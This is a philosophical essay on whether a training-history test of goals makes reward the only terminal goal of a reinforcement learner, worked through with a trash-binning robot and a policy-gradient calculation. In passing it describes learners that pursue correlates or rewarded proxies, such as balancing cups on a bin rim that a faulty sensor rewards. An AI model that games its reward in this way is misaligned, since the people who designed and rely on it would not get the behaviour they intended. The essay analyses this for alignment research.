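# Does a Training-History Test Make Reward a Reinforcement Learner's Only Terminal Goal?

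## Reward, terminal goals and purposes fixed by history

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, called reward, and the training process adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method is used to train programs that play video games or steer robots, and to refine language models. Researchers call such a program an agent, and people naturally describe it as having goals, such as winning the game or clearing the floor. An agent pursues a terminal goal for itself and an instrumental goal only because it serves some further goal. The two are hard to tell apart even in people. For a program, one proposal is to look at what its training selected for. The obvious objection is that training strengthened each of the agent's dispositions only because it led to reward, so every goal except reward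 would count as instrumental.

### A robot, a bin and a number

Engineers might train a robot in a room with a bin and trash on the floor. At each moment, the robot receives an observation from its camera and takes an action, such as rolling forward, turning, or opening or closing its gripper. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and it is close to random at the start of training. The engineers write a reward function that outputs a positive number when a piece of trash lands in the bin and zero the rest of the time. This number is the reward signal, and trash being in the bin is the rewarded condition. The two are easy to confuse because they occur together throughout training, but the rewarded condition is a fact about the room, while the reward signal is a quantity inside a computer.

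Eventually the robot drops a can into the bin by chance. The training process then updates the policy, strengthening dispositions that led up to the reward. Working out which ones to strengthen is the problem of credit assignment, which is difficult because reward comes late. The robot gets no reward for driving to the can, gripping it or turning towards the bin, only for letting go. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that in Q-learning, a common method, the algorithm passes credit back through the sequence of actions over many repetitions, until the early steps have high estimated values too. The target is total reward over a whole episode, so the robot can learn to forgo a small immediate reward for a larger one later.

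Reward gives a learner less information than the correct answer would. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, was trained by supervised learning. Each photograph came with the correct label, one of a thousand, and after each guess the training process adjusted the network towards that label. The robot gets a score but is never shown the right movement. Its movements also change the situation it faces next, so if it knocks a can under the table, it then has to deal with the can there.

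Suppose also that every training room had grey walls. The walls were a correlate of reward: they were present each time the robot earned it but did not cause it. A policy may still come to depend on them. The engineers may later stop training, freeze the policy and put the robot to work. The robot then needs no reward signal to keep crossing the room and dropping cans in the bin.

### Sorting goals by belief

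Philosophers ordinarily classify desires by the beliefs that sustain them. In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) calls an agent's desire D instrumental if and only if the agent has D solely because it believes that satisfying D will promote the satisfaction of some other desire, D′. All other desires are ultimate, which here means the same as terminal. Satisfying one desire can promote the satisfaction of another by causing it, as when someone wants to see a dentist to get rid of a toothache, or by constituting it, as when someone wants to score more than her opponent to win a match.

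Because of the word "solely", a desire can be terminal even if it also serves other ends. A pianist may believe that playing earns her money and friends, but if she would still want to play after losing that belief, her desire to play is terminal. Garson allows that an agent may have several terminal desires, that they may conflict, and that a desire can change between instrumental and terminal, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and ends up simply wanting to run.

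To apply this to the robot, we would have to show that it desires to grip the can, that it believes gripping helps to get the can into the bin, and that the desire depends on the belief. How hard that is depends on what counts as a belief, which Garson deliberately leaves open. Most non-human animals have no beliefs if beliefs need the right sort of formal or syntactic structure, but if simpler belief-like states are enough, many animals qualify and some machines might.

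Some machines look promising on the looser standard. The learning algorithm R-Max keeps one table of which state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state, and it chooses actions by calculating several steps ahead. A table entry can play a role something like that of a belief, because changing the entry may change the choice. DQN, a network that reached human-level play on Atari games in 2015, is a much weaker candidate. It takes in pixels, estimates the value of each available action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The method doesn't require the network to represent which screen its action will lead to, and the network has no explicit goal.

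The belief-based definition counts a desire as terminal unless it depends on a belief. Taken literally, this has the awkward consequence that an agent with desires of some kind but no beliefs has only terminal desires. The robot's desire to close its gripper would then be as terminal as its desire to have the can in the bin. One could consistently reply that such a machine has no desires either, but this abandons the question for a large class of systems whose behaviour plainly has a means-end structure.

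Butlin faces a version of this difficulty when he asks what makes something an agent. An account based on reasoning at the moment of action would struggle to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning about which output to produce. Yet their outputs have very different explanations. AlexNet outputs "panda" because that was the correct label for similar pictures in training. DQN moves left because moving left in similar positions led to points, perhaps many steps later. Butlin therefore appeals to history, since the difference shows up in how each network came to be the way it is.

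### Purposes without beliefs

Biologists have long attributed purposes to things that believe nothing. The heart is for pumping blood. It also makes a thumping noise, and it is not for that. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright offered a short account of what such claims amount to, with two clauses. The function of X is Z if:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

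Pumping meets clause (b) because hearts bring it about, and clause (a) because it helps explain why hearts exist. Thumping meets only clause (b). Philosophers call this type of account etiological, from the Greek word for cause, because it bases a thing's function on the causal history that put the thing there.

The formula counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse's 1976 counterexample is a leak in a gas hose. The escaping gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, so the leak persists. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of its being there. Both clauses hold, so the formula implies that the leak has a function, although hardly anyone thinks it does.

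No selection process produced the leak. In *Learning and Selection Processes*, Marc Artiga (2010) sets out a repaired definition that he expects many philosophers in this tradition to accept. A thing d of kind D has the function F if past members of D did F, a selection process favoured the members that did F over competitors that did something else, and these facts partly explain why d exists. Selection here requires that members of the kind are copies of one another, that the copying introduces variation, and that interaction with the surroundings makes some variants multiply more than others. Past hearts pumped, natural selection favoured them for pumping, and this partly explains why anyone has a heart today. The leak lasted, but it did not descend from earlier leaks or outcompete anything. Butlin notes that this selected-effects theory is a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology.

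The main advantage of defining a thing's purpose by its history is that a broken thing can still have a purpose. Ruth Garrett Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a diseased heart may be unable to pump although pumping is still what it is for, and that a defective can opener is for opening cans even if no amount of force will make it open one. If a thing's function were instead some capacity it has now, the diseased heart and the broken opener would have no function to fail at. That account would also give clouds the function of producing rain within the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose.

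Millikan's definition has a strange consequence for accidental copies. She imagines that a cosmic accident has just assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of the reader. The thing in its chest that looks like a heart is not for pumping, since the double has no history of the right kind. She accepts this, and compares the apparent heart to fool's gold. Her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and is not meant to describe what speakers have in mind when they use the word "function". William Harvey could find out what the heart does for the body without having heard of natural selection. She adds that nothing remotely as complex as the double has ever actually existed without the relevant history.

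That last reassurance is weaker for software. An engineer can easily record what a policy trained by reinforcement learning does and train a second network to imitate it by supervised learning. The two would behave alike, but reward would have shaped only the original. Butlin considers this case and holds that the imitator is not an agent, because its status depends on its history as well as its present dispositions. Anyone who fixes purposes by history has to be willing to treat two systems differently even when their behavior is indistinguishable.

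### From natural selection to learning

A robot's habits did not evolve, so the theory of functions applies to them only if learning can do what natural selection does. Several philosophers have argued that it can. Teleological theories of mental representation already allow for more than one kind of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their proponents generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, whether by natural selection or by some other natural process of selection.

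Millikan built the extension into her definition from the beginning. Roughly, an item can get a proper function in two ways. It may be a reproduction of earlier items that performed the function, and exist because they did. Or it may be made by a device that has the function itself and normally performs it by making such items, in which case the item's function is derived. The definition covers learned behaviours, customs, words and tools as well as organs. She even claims that the functions of conscious purposes and intentions coincide with their contents, so that what an intention is for would be the same as what it is an intention to do.

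Garson separates a desire's function from its content more sharply. He pictures an agent with a pool of terminal desires, some perhaps innate and others acquired. Desires that are in some way associated with pleasure tend to persist, and the rest drop out. If a desire's function is to bring about whatever caused it to persist, then the surviving desires have the function of bringing pleasure. But their content, what they are desires for, may be another person's welfare rather than pleasure. He concedes that the parallel with natural selection is far from perfect, partly because desires do not really reproduce.

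Nicholas Shea, whose account Butlin adopts, treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two ways in which a feature can become stable in a population or a system because of its effects, and so acquire the function of producing them. He pairs the two because both build complex systems that bring outcomes about robustly. The parallel need not be perfect for him, and he does not look for one general definition that would admit hearts and learned habits while excluding gas leaks. Butlin applies the idea to artificial networks. Training preserves combinations of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that have the right effects and modifies the others, so a pattern of weights in the robot can have a function in much the way a heart does. Butlin adds that learning mechanisms are themselves products of evolution or design and have functions of their own, which makes it less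 arbitrary to find standards of success in what they produce.

The best case for saying that learning really is selection, and doesn't only resemble it, is operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats actions that have been rewarded. Artiga describes a rat in a chamber with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever delivers food if the light is on. The rat presses by chance, eats, and after some repetitions tends to press when the light comes on. This seems to have the ingredients of selection: the rat tries different things, it repeats some of them, and the results determine which ones it repeats more. An innate rule about levers could not explain the outcome, since levers played no part in the evolution of rats. On this view, which Artiga also finds in David Papineau and probably in Fred Dretske, the rat's lever-pressing has acquired a new function within the rat's lifetime.

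Much other learning does not work by selection. Children learn grammar even though their parents do not correct every "goed" to "went". A lion cub learns how to hunt by watching its elders, long before it has tried anything that could succeed or fail. In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Justine Kingsbury concludes that some learning processes are selection processes and many are not, and Artiga accepts this. The concession makes little difference for reinforcement learning, because the robot learns much as the rat does. Its early movements vary, and reward determines which ones it repeats. But a robot that first learned by copying human demonstrations, or a language model that learned to predict text before it received any reward, may have dispositions that reward never selected.

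Carolyn Price raised a subtler worry, about mistakes in learning. One mouse falls ill after eating aconite, which is poisonous, and learns to avoid it. Another falls ill after eating blackberries that acid rain spoiled that morning, and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in its diet. The second mouse has learned the wrong thing, although both mice learned in the same way. If learning alone determined what a mouse is supposed to do, the second mouse would have made no mistake. Price infers that the standard comes from innate functions, which learning only develops. Artiga replies that inherited and acquired standards can both apply. Evolution has given many animals a mechanism that works by a rule like "do whatever gets reinforced", and to follow that rule is to acquire new functions. Mislearning occurs when a reinforced behaviour fails to raise the animal's fitness, which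 is what the mechanism evolved to do. The reply seems right, and it also applies to machines. If the robot's bin sensor also fired for cups balanced on the rim, the robot might learn to balance cups there. It would have learned exactly the behaviour that was rewarded while failing to do what its engineers built it to do.

### The etiological test

If learning can confer functions, there is a way of sorting goals that makes no mention of beliefs. It is the etiological test:

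> A learned goal is terminal if training selected for it in its own right, and instrumental if training selected for it only as a means to something else.

Under Garson's belief-based definition, D is instrumental when the agent has it only because the agent believes that D promotes D′. The etiological test replaces that belief with a fact about training, so D is instrumental when the agent has it only because D did promote D′ during training. Butlin also makes goals depend on the past, since he holds that nothing has goals without a particular kind of history of learning or selection.

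Suppose some of the trash in the training rooms was behind a closet door, and the robot learned to open it. The habit grew stronger because opening the door led to cans, and cans led to trash in the bin. If the closet had always been empty, the habit would not have formed, so opening doors is an instrumental goal. The engineers tied reward to trash in the bin, and that seems to be what the training selected for in its own right. The grey walls are like the heart's thumping in the biological case, because they were present throughout but don't explain why the behavior was reinforced.

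Most people would want these verdicts, and the test reaches them without anyone having to search the robot's weights for a belief about doors. As in the selected-effects theory, failure is also compatible with having a purpose. If the robot is put in a room with no bin and carries a can around without ever letting go, it still has the goal of getting trash into a bin, much as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. The evidence the test requires is also available, because engineers write the reward function themselves and can record every update, whereas philosophers have yet to agree on what a belief in a network like DQN would be.

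## The argument that only reward passes the test

The etiological test counts opening the closet door and gripping cans as instrumental, and getting trash in the bin as terminal. But trash in the bin also made a sensor fire, the reward function then output a positive number, and the training process used that number to change the policy. Just as the robot would not have learned to open a closet that was always empty, it would not have learned to put trash in the bin if the number had always been zero. Anyone who calls opening the door a means for this reason seems committed to saying the same about putting trash in the bin.

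In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning retains a disposition because of the disposition's effects.
2. The only effect to which the training update responds is reward.
3. So whatever else a disposition achieves, training selected for it only as a means to reward.
4. By the etiological test, a learned goal is terminal only if training selected for it in its own right.
5. So, of all the goals that an agent could acquire through reinforcement learning, only reward can be terminal.

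Much of the argument's strength comes from the fact that it makes no claims about the agent's psychology. Pointing out that the robot has no idea that a number exists would not answer it. The etiological test does not depend on what the agent believes, so its defender can't appeal to beliefs when the verdict is unwelcome.

The conclusion is that only reward *can* be terminal, which is weaker than saying that the robot has reward as a goal. If the robot lacks that goal, the argument implies that it has instrumental goals but no terminal ones. That is odd but not contradictory, since a heart's pumping serves survival without survival being a goal of the heart. To show that the robot does aim at reward, one would have to add that an agent aims at whatever training selects for in its own right. Millikan's claim that the functions of intentions coincide with their contents favors this premise,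 while Garson's separation of function from content counts against it.

Butlin comes close to asserting the premises. He holds that an effect can give a learned feature its function only by helping to bring about the right kind of feedback, and that reinforcement learning repeats only those actions that contribute to greater cumulative reward. But he doesn't infer that trained systems have reward in mind. His account of goals identifies the standard by which an agent's actions succeed or fail. He cautions that it is not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit. Someone could therefore accept that reward sets this standard while denying that the robot is pursuing reward. The philosopher Michael Slote had earlier made an argument of the same form about human desires.

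### What the update depends on

Premise 2 is a claim about how training works, and the mathematics makes it easy to check. One common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward R. In its simplest form the rule is:

> change in parameters = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the policy, such as a network's weights. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity grows as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(a|s) therefore makes the action just taken more likely. Using the logarithm divides the gradient of π(a|s) by the action's current probability, which compensates for frequent actions getting more updates.

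R is the reward or, in a task with many steps, the total reward from that moment until the end of the episode. The baseline b is a number to compare R with, often the average of past rewards. The action becomes more likely if R is above the baseline and less likely if R is below it. The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far one experience moves the parameters. The choice of baseline can make learning much less noisy, but it doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to one and so the baseline's contributions cancel across the actions.

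For example, the robot might be holding a can over the bin, able either to release it or to keep holding it. The policy stores a score for each action, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. In this example, α is 0.4 and b is 0.5. The robot releases the can, which drops into the bin, and R is 1.

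The factor α(R − b) is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. For a policy of this kind, the gradient's entry for the chosen action's logit is one minus that action's probability, or 0.5. The entry for the other action's logit is minus that action's probability, or −0.5. Multiplying these entries by 0.2 raises the logit for releasing by 0.1 and lowers the logit for holding by 0.1. The probability of releasing becomes e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + e^−0.1), or about 0.55. A second success with the same baseline raises it to about 0.59. Repeated updates like these form a habit, and no term in the calculation represents a can or a bin. The room affects the update only through s, which the camera recorded before the robot acted, and through R.

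### Cutting the channel

During ordinary training, the robot gets reward when trash lands in the bin, so a record of successes can't show which of the two the update depends on. We can find out by considering cases where only one occurs. Suppose a technician unplugs the cable that carries the bin sensor's signal to the training computer. The robot releases the can, the can lands in the bin, and R is 0. Then α(R − b) is −0.2, the logit for releasing falls by 0.1, the other rises by 0.1, and the probability of releasing drops to about 0.45. The robot did what its engineers wanted, but training made it less likely to do it again. Now suppose instead that the can bounces off the rim onto the floor, but a faulty sensor sends the signal anyway. R is 1, and the probability of releasing rises to 0.55.

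| After the robot opens its gripper | R | New probability of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| The can lands in the bin and the signal arrives | 1 | about 0.55 |
| The can lands in the bin but the cable is unplugged | 0 | about 0.45 |
| The can misses but a fault sends the signal | 1 | about 0.55 |
| The can misses and no signal arrives | 0 | about 0.45 |

Once R is fixed, where the can is makes no difference to this update. The drop to 0.45 depends on the baseline. With b at 0, an unrewarded success would leave the probability at 0.5, and a rewarded one would raise it to about 0.60. But no choice of baseline makes the update depend on trash that produces no signal.

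The trash still mattered more than the grey walls. In a room with a working cable, taking away the trash takes away the reward, while repainting the walls doesn't. Premise 3 calls the trash a means and not a mere accompaniment because it helped to cause the reward. The arithmetic doesn't show whether training thereby selected *for* trash in the bin or only *of* it, carrying it along with what really counted.

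Premise 2 needs a repair for tasks with delayed reward, because many algorithms learn from predictions of reward as well as from reward itself. Q-learning, which passes credit back through a sequence of actions, updates its estimates using an error that Butlin gives as R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If the robot drives up to a can, it gets no reward for doing so. When γ is 0.9, the best action beside the can has an estimated value of 0.8, and driving has an estimated value of 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5, or 0.22. The estimate for driving rises even though R is 0. The update responds to the robot's arrival beside the can, so premise 2 is false as it stands.

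The natural repair is to say that the update responds only to reward and to predictions that the agent learned from reward. If the cable stays unplugged and the robot goes on learning, its estimate for releasing the can will fall, then its estimate for gripping the can, and then its estimate for driving to it, because the value of arriving beside a can came from reward. This is enough for premise 3 in most cases. However, predictions can be wrong, and an estimate that is too high may strengthen a move towards a place where the robot has never received reward.

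### Goals that did not come from reward

The argument covers only what an agent acquired through reward, but agents usually start with some tendencies already built in. For example, engineers sometimes deliberately set a new learner's value estimates too high. On a standard test problem with ten options whose true values lie near 0, they may start every estimate at 5. Each option the learner tries yields less than its estimate, so the estimate falls and the learner switches to another, trying all ten several times. This tendency to explore comes from the initial settings, not from selection by reward, and it fades as rewards correct the estimates.

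Imitation is another source. Training moves a robot that copies human demonstrations towards the recorded action whether or not a reward follows, so premise 1 doesn't apply to it. The premise also doesn't apply to a network that imitates a reward-trained policy, although reward explains the recorded behaviour that the network copies.

For language models the exemption may be very large. As Butlin explains, a model such as GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The feedback is the word that actually came next, and the model's guesses don't affect the text it sees afterwards. Engineers then refined GPT-3 into InstructGPT using reinforcement learning based on people's judgements of its answers. Suppose the resulting model tends to explain its reasoning. It may have picked up the tendency from text, before it received any reward. If reward later kept the tendency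 from fading, the argument applies to its survival but not its origin. If reward neither strengthened nor weakened it, the argument doesn't apply at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner denies that selecting agents for high reward makes them aim at reward, but says he has not yet tried to analyse the effect of such pretraining.

Among the policies it covers, the argument matters most for those that contain nothing like a representation of reward. The R-Max algorithm plans with tables of expected rewards, which is a straightforward reason to call it a reward maximizer, whatever its history. The two-logit policy holds only a score for releasing the can and a score for holding on to it. Calling reward its only possible terminal goal is a much bolder claim, and it rests only on the policy's history.

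### The reward hypothesis

The conclusion of this argument differs from the reward hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse. Richard Sutton stated the hypothesis in 2004, and Sutton and Barto repeat it in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). According to the hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal. This is a claim about what reward can express. Given a goal, someone could write a reward function such that pursuing the goal well amounts to collecting as much reward as possible. The hypothesis does not cover what an agent comes to aim at after training on that function.

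Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from standard utility theory:

- The preferences rank every pair of options, if only as equally good.
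- They never run in a circle.
- They stay the same when an equal chance of some third option is mixed into both sides of a comparison.
- For any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Adding the same step t to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. Preferences fit the formula u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) if and only if they meet all five conditions. In this formula, the worth of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest.

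So Bowling and colleagues specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. Some goals don't meet those conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reads the hypothesis as a claim about any goal a designer might conceive of, and points out that a reward function can't encode values that are impossible to compare or have no common measure. An engineer who thought tidiness and kindness could not be weighed against each other would have to give up that view to write a reward function for both.

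The designer's preferences can also differ from the learner's. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case where the agent holds the preferences from the case where a designer holds them and a different agent does the learning. The robot belongs to the second case. Its engineers' preference for a clean floor might satisfy every condition in the theorem, and the robot might still have learned something else.

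On one reading, the reward hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that if a goal is just a desired behaviour, meaning a fixed choice of action in each situation, then a suitable reward function always exists, such as one that gives +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. A robot that bins trash and one that drives in circles each maximize some reward function that a person could write down years later, even if neither robot ever received a reward. The argument about terminal goals concerns only the reward signal that the robot received during training, so it does not depend on whether the reward hypothesis is true. The robot's habits would owe their strength to that signal even if some human purposes could not be expressed numerically.

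The field's vocabulary makes the two claims easy to confuse. One traditional use of the word "goal" refers specifically to maximizing reward, a use that *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) criticizes as limiting. Sutton and Barto describe the idea behind their early work in 1979 as a "hedonistic" learning system, one that wants something and adapts to maximize a special signal. But they also insist on separating the reinforcement learning problem from the methods that solve it, and say that failing to do so causes many confusions. Maximizing reward is the goal of the problem by stipulation, but it takes further argument to show that it is also the goal of the policy that a given method produces.

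### Ainslie on reward and human goals

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) makes a claim about people similar to the first half of the argument. He argues that behavioural goals must be based on patterns of reward because natural selection is too slow to supply them. Evolution shaped the brain's reward mechanism, but the rewards it specified go out of date when circumstances change. Selection may favour a gene that makes alcohol less attractive, as it has in some populations, but this takes generations, so reward has to shape stable goals within one lifetime. In his view, the link between reward and fitness is purely historical, and reward can even work against fitness, as when birth control raises people's welfare but lowers the number of children they have.

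Ainslie extends this to addiction. He argues that addicts' choices depend on the same reward process as everyone else's and differ only in their timing. An addictive preference is temporary, perhaps because the addict overvalues rewards that are close at hand, whereas a goal in the proper sense lasts through such changes in preference.

None of this commits Ainslie to the view that only reward is terminal. Reward can shape a goal without being what the goal aims at, and Ainslie allows for something that looks like an acquired terminal goal. People often pursue a proxy, a visible stand-in for a goal that they can't observe directly. He writes that a proxy "may turn into a goal in its own right" if it makes a good enough story. In one of his examples, a buyer's belief that Matisse painted their picture can be rewarding entirely within the imagination.

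Ainslie's argument from the slowness of evolution is also inconclusive. It shows that natural selection can't keep goals up to date, but an inherited attachment to one's own children could be out of date in some circumstances and still be a goal that nobody had to learn from reward. Anyone who wants to combine his view with the etiological test has to explain why the history should begin with reward. Ainslie sets fitness aside because its connection with our goals lies in the past, but the test depends only on the past. If natural selection kept the brain's reward mechanism because it led to offspring, the reasoning that ruled out trash in the bin as a terminal goal would rule out reward too.

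## Which effect in the causal chain counts as the purpose

When the robot drops a can into the bin during training, each event causes the next:

disposition to release the can → gripper opens → can lands in bin → sensor fires → computer records reward → update strengthens the disposition

Every link before the last helps explain why the robot still has the disposition a week later. If the gripper had jammed, the can had bounced out, the sensor had failed or the computer had recorded a zero, the update would not have strengthened the disposition. So several effects fit the etiological definition of a function. According to the argument that only reward can be terminal, the reward is the purpose and everything before it is a means.

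Biology has the same problem. The heart pumps, which circulates blood, which brings nutrients to cells and removes waste, which keeps the animal alive. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, ask whether the heart has one function or several, and whether the answer depends on who is asking. A cardiologist may say the heart is for pumping, while a lung specialist may say it is for bringing nutrients to cells.

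### Selection for and selection of

The field's main tool for such questions is the distinction the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 between selection *for* a property and selection *of* it. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the child's toy that Sober used as an illustration. Two perforated layers divide a cylinder into three levels, and the holes in the upper layer are larger than those in the lower one. The toy holds small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls. After the toy is shaken, the bottom level contains only the small red balls.

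All the balls at the bottom are small and red, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of red balls. But the toy selected only *for* smallness, because the balls' size let them through the holes and their colour had no effect. A small blue ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red ball would have stayed at the top.

Trash in the bin is like the size of the balls, and the grey walls of the robot's training rooms are like their colour, because the trash in the bin helped to produce the reward and, through it, the update, while the walls did not. By Sober's standard, then, training selected for putting trash in the bin.

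Turner seems to deny this difference between causes and correlates. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he imagines an agent that gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal state, where the goal also happens to be the only red object around. He claims that selecting for reward then selects both for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. In general, he says, selection for reward selects equally strongly for all of reward's necessary and sufficient conditions.

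In Sober's vocabulary, it is a mistake to say that training selected for reaching red objects. Training selected for reaching the goal, which happened to be red. The agent would still get reward for reaching the goal if someone painted it blue, but it would get none for reaching a red chair in the corner.

Turner's underlying point still holds after the correction. If the goal is always red and nothing else is, policies that aim for red objects, the goal or the reward itself all collect the same reward, so reward alone can't favour any of them. This supports Turner's conclusion that earning a lot of reward in training is poor evidence that an agent is after reward. But the point concerns which policies are left at the end of training, and two policies can both be left even though only one of them responds to the feature that produced the reward.

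An agent may also use a correlate to find the thing that earns reward. Leopard frogs snap at small dark things that move past them at the right speed. They can't see well enough to tell a fly from a pellet, but where they evolved, enough of the dark moving things were flies. Many philosophers reason about the frog as Sober does about the balls. They argue that the mechanism would not have evolved if the dark specks had been pellets, and that frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They conclude that selection was for catching flies, and that responding to dark specks is only the frog's way of catching them. Likewise, an agent might use redness to find its goal even though training did not select for reaching red things.

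### Links on a single chain

Sober's distinction separates effects in the causal chain from side effects outside it. It is much less clear that the distinction can separate one effect in the chain from another, as the argument about reward requires.

In 1995 the philosopher Karen Neander described an antelope with a trait that altered its haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This increased the antelope's oxygen uptake, which allowed it to live on higher ground, which helped it leave more offspring. Neander observed that the trait produced each later effect by producing the one before it. Unlike redness and smallness in the toy, these effects aren't competing explanations of the selection, because each contributes to it only together with the others.

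Goode and Griffiths (1995) argued in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* that applying Sober's test to effects like these leads to absurdity. Their example is the polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. A warm coat would have spread even if it weighed little, but a heavy coat that didn't keep the bear warm would not have. So natural selection favoured the coat for its warmth, and the weight was a side effect, as a biologist would agree.

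A coat is fitness-enhancing if it helps the bear survive and reproduce. A coat that enhanced fitness without being warm would have spread, but not one that was warm without enhancing fitness. By the same reasoning, then, natural selection favoured the coat only for enhancing fitness and never for its warmth. The argument applies equally to every trait of every organism, so all traits would have been selected only for enhancing fitness. If what an animal's state represents depends on what selection favoured it for detecting, the frog's visual system would represent fitness-enhancing things instead of flies.

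The argument that only reward can be terminal relies on the cases of the unplugged cable and the faulty sensor, where trash in the bin and reward did not occur together and the update depended on the reward. It concludes that training selected for reward and never for trash in the bin, but the same reasoning would imply that the polar bear's coat is not for warmth.

Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat explanations at different levels as competitors. Suppose we replace the perforated layers of the toy with a device that lets only red balls through. It selects for redness, and it also selects for colour as opposed to size. These don't compete, because red is a colour, so it would be silly to ask which of them the device *really* selects for. It does make sense to ask whether the device selects for red or blue, or for colour or size.

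Artiga objects that warmth and fitness are not related like red and colour. A ball cannot be red without having a colour, so there is no way to keep the redness and take away the colour. But a coat could be warm without enhancing fitness, or enhance fitness without being warm. Both comparisons make sense, so the difference in levels is no reason to rule them out. Artiga is right, and his objection applies to the robot too, since trash in the bin and reward can each occur without the other.

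But there is a simpler reason to think the test doesn't rule out the earlier link. Suppose three dominoes stand in a row, so that the first knocks over the second and the second knocks over the third. If we remove the second, the first can fall without the third falling. If we push the second by hand, the third falls while the first is still standing. These results show that the first domino knocks over the third by way of the second, not that it never knocks over the third.

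According to Sober, there is selection for a property when that property causes the result. Separating the properties only helps us find out which one is the cause, and it works well for redness and smallness because at most one of them caused the result. When one thing causes a result through another, both are causes. During ordinary training, trash in the bin caused the reward, and the reward caused the update. So even if the update depends only on reward and what the agent has learned from reward, as the argument's repaired second premise claims, training also selected for putting trash in the bin.

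This leaves several purposes where we wanted one. Goode and Griffiths accept this indeterminacy as real but harmless. A population geneticist may say that the frog detects fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects dark moving spots. These descriptions don't conflict, because each scientist is explaining something different.

The etiological test can't be that flexible. It has to classify putting trash in the bin as a terminal or an instrumental goal, and the classification shouldn't depend on which specialist applies the test. Artiga argues similarly that teleological theories fail if what the frog represents depends on an observer's interests, because they were supposed to explain how a frog can represent anything without relying on someone else's mind. He also argues that defenders of these theories haven't solved the problem, because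 their comparisons between flies and dark specks go beyond what Sober's distinction supports.

### The nearest effect

Neander proposed a partial solution based on how biologists talk about malfunction. If a female mammal is infertile because her Fallopian tubes are blocked, her ovaries are not helping to produce a pregnancy, which is part of what they evolved to do. Still, no biologist would say that her ovaries were malfunctioning. Neander counted every effect on the chain as a function, but when an organ achieves only some of its effects, she used the most specific one to decide whether it is malfunctioning. This is the effect that the organ produces directly.

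Fagerberg and Garson go further and say that the nearest effect is the only function. The heart is for pumping, and what follows from pumping is a benefit. They offer three arguments for this:

- If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs. A function is supposed to be the distinctive contribution of a part, and this one would be shared by every organ in the body.
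- When a car won't start, all the parts of its engine are failing to make it go. A mechanic has to find the part that is failing at its own job.
- An animal that never meets a mate does not have heart disease, although its heart is no longer helping it to reproduce.

The robot example gives these arguments some support. When the technician unplugs the cable, the robot's habit of releasing cans stops producing reward. If the habit's function were to produce reward, it would be failing, and so would the habits of driving to cans and gripping them. But the sensible repair is to plug the cable back in, which leaves the habits unchanged. If their function were to produce reward, all of the robot's habits would also be malfunctioning for the rest of its service once the engineers had frozen the policy and put it to work without a reward signal, even if it kept the floor clean.

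However, the nearest effect of the habit is that the gripper opens. The can lands in the bin only if the bin is there, and the habit doesn't put the bin there. Fagerberg and Garson assign more distant effects to larger systems, so that circulating the blood is the function of the circulatory system, not the heart. Similarly, getting trash into the bin would be the function of the whole robot, and producing reward would be the function of a larger arrangement that includes the sensor, the cable and the training computer. Under the nearest-effect rule, then, reward is not the function of any of the robot's habits. But the rule treats opening the closet door and opening the gripper alike, as the functions of the habits that produce them, so it can't be used to tell which of the goals served by these habits are terminal.

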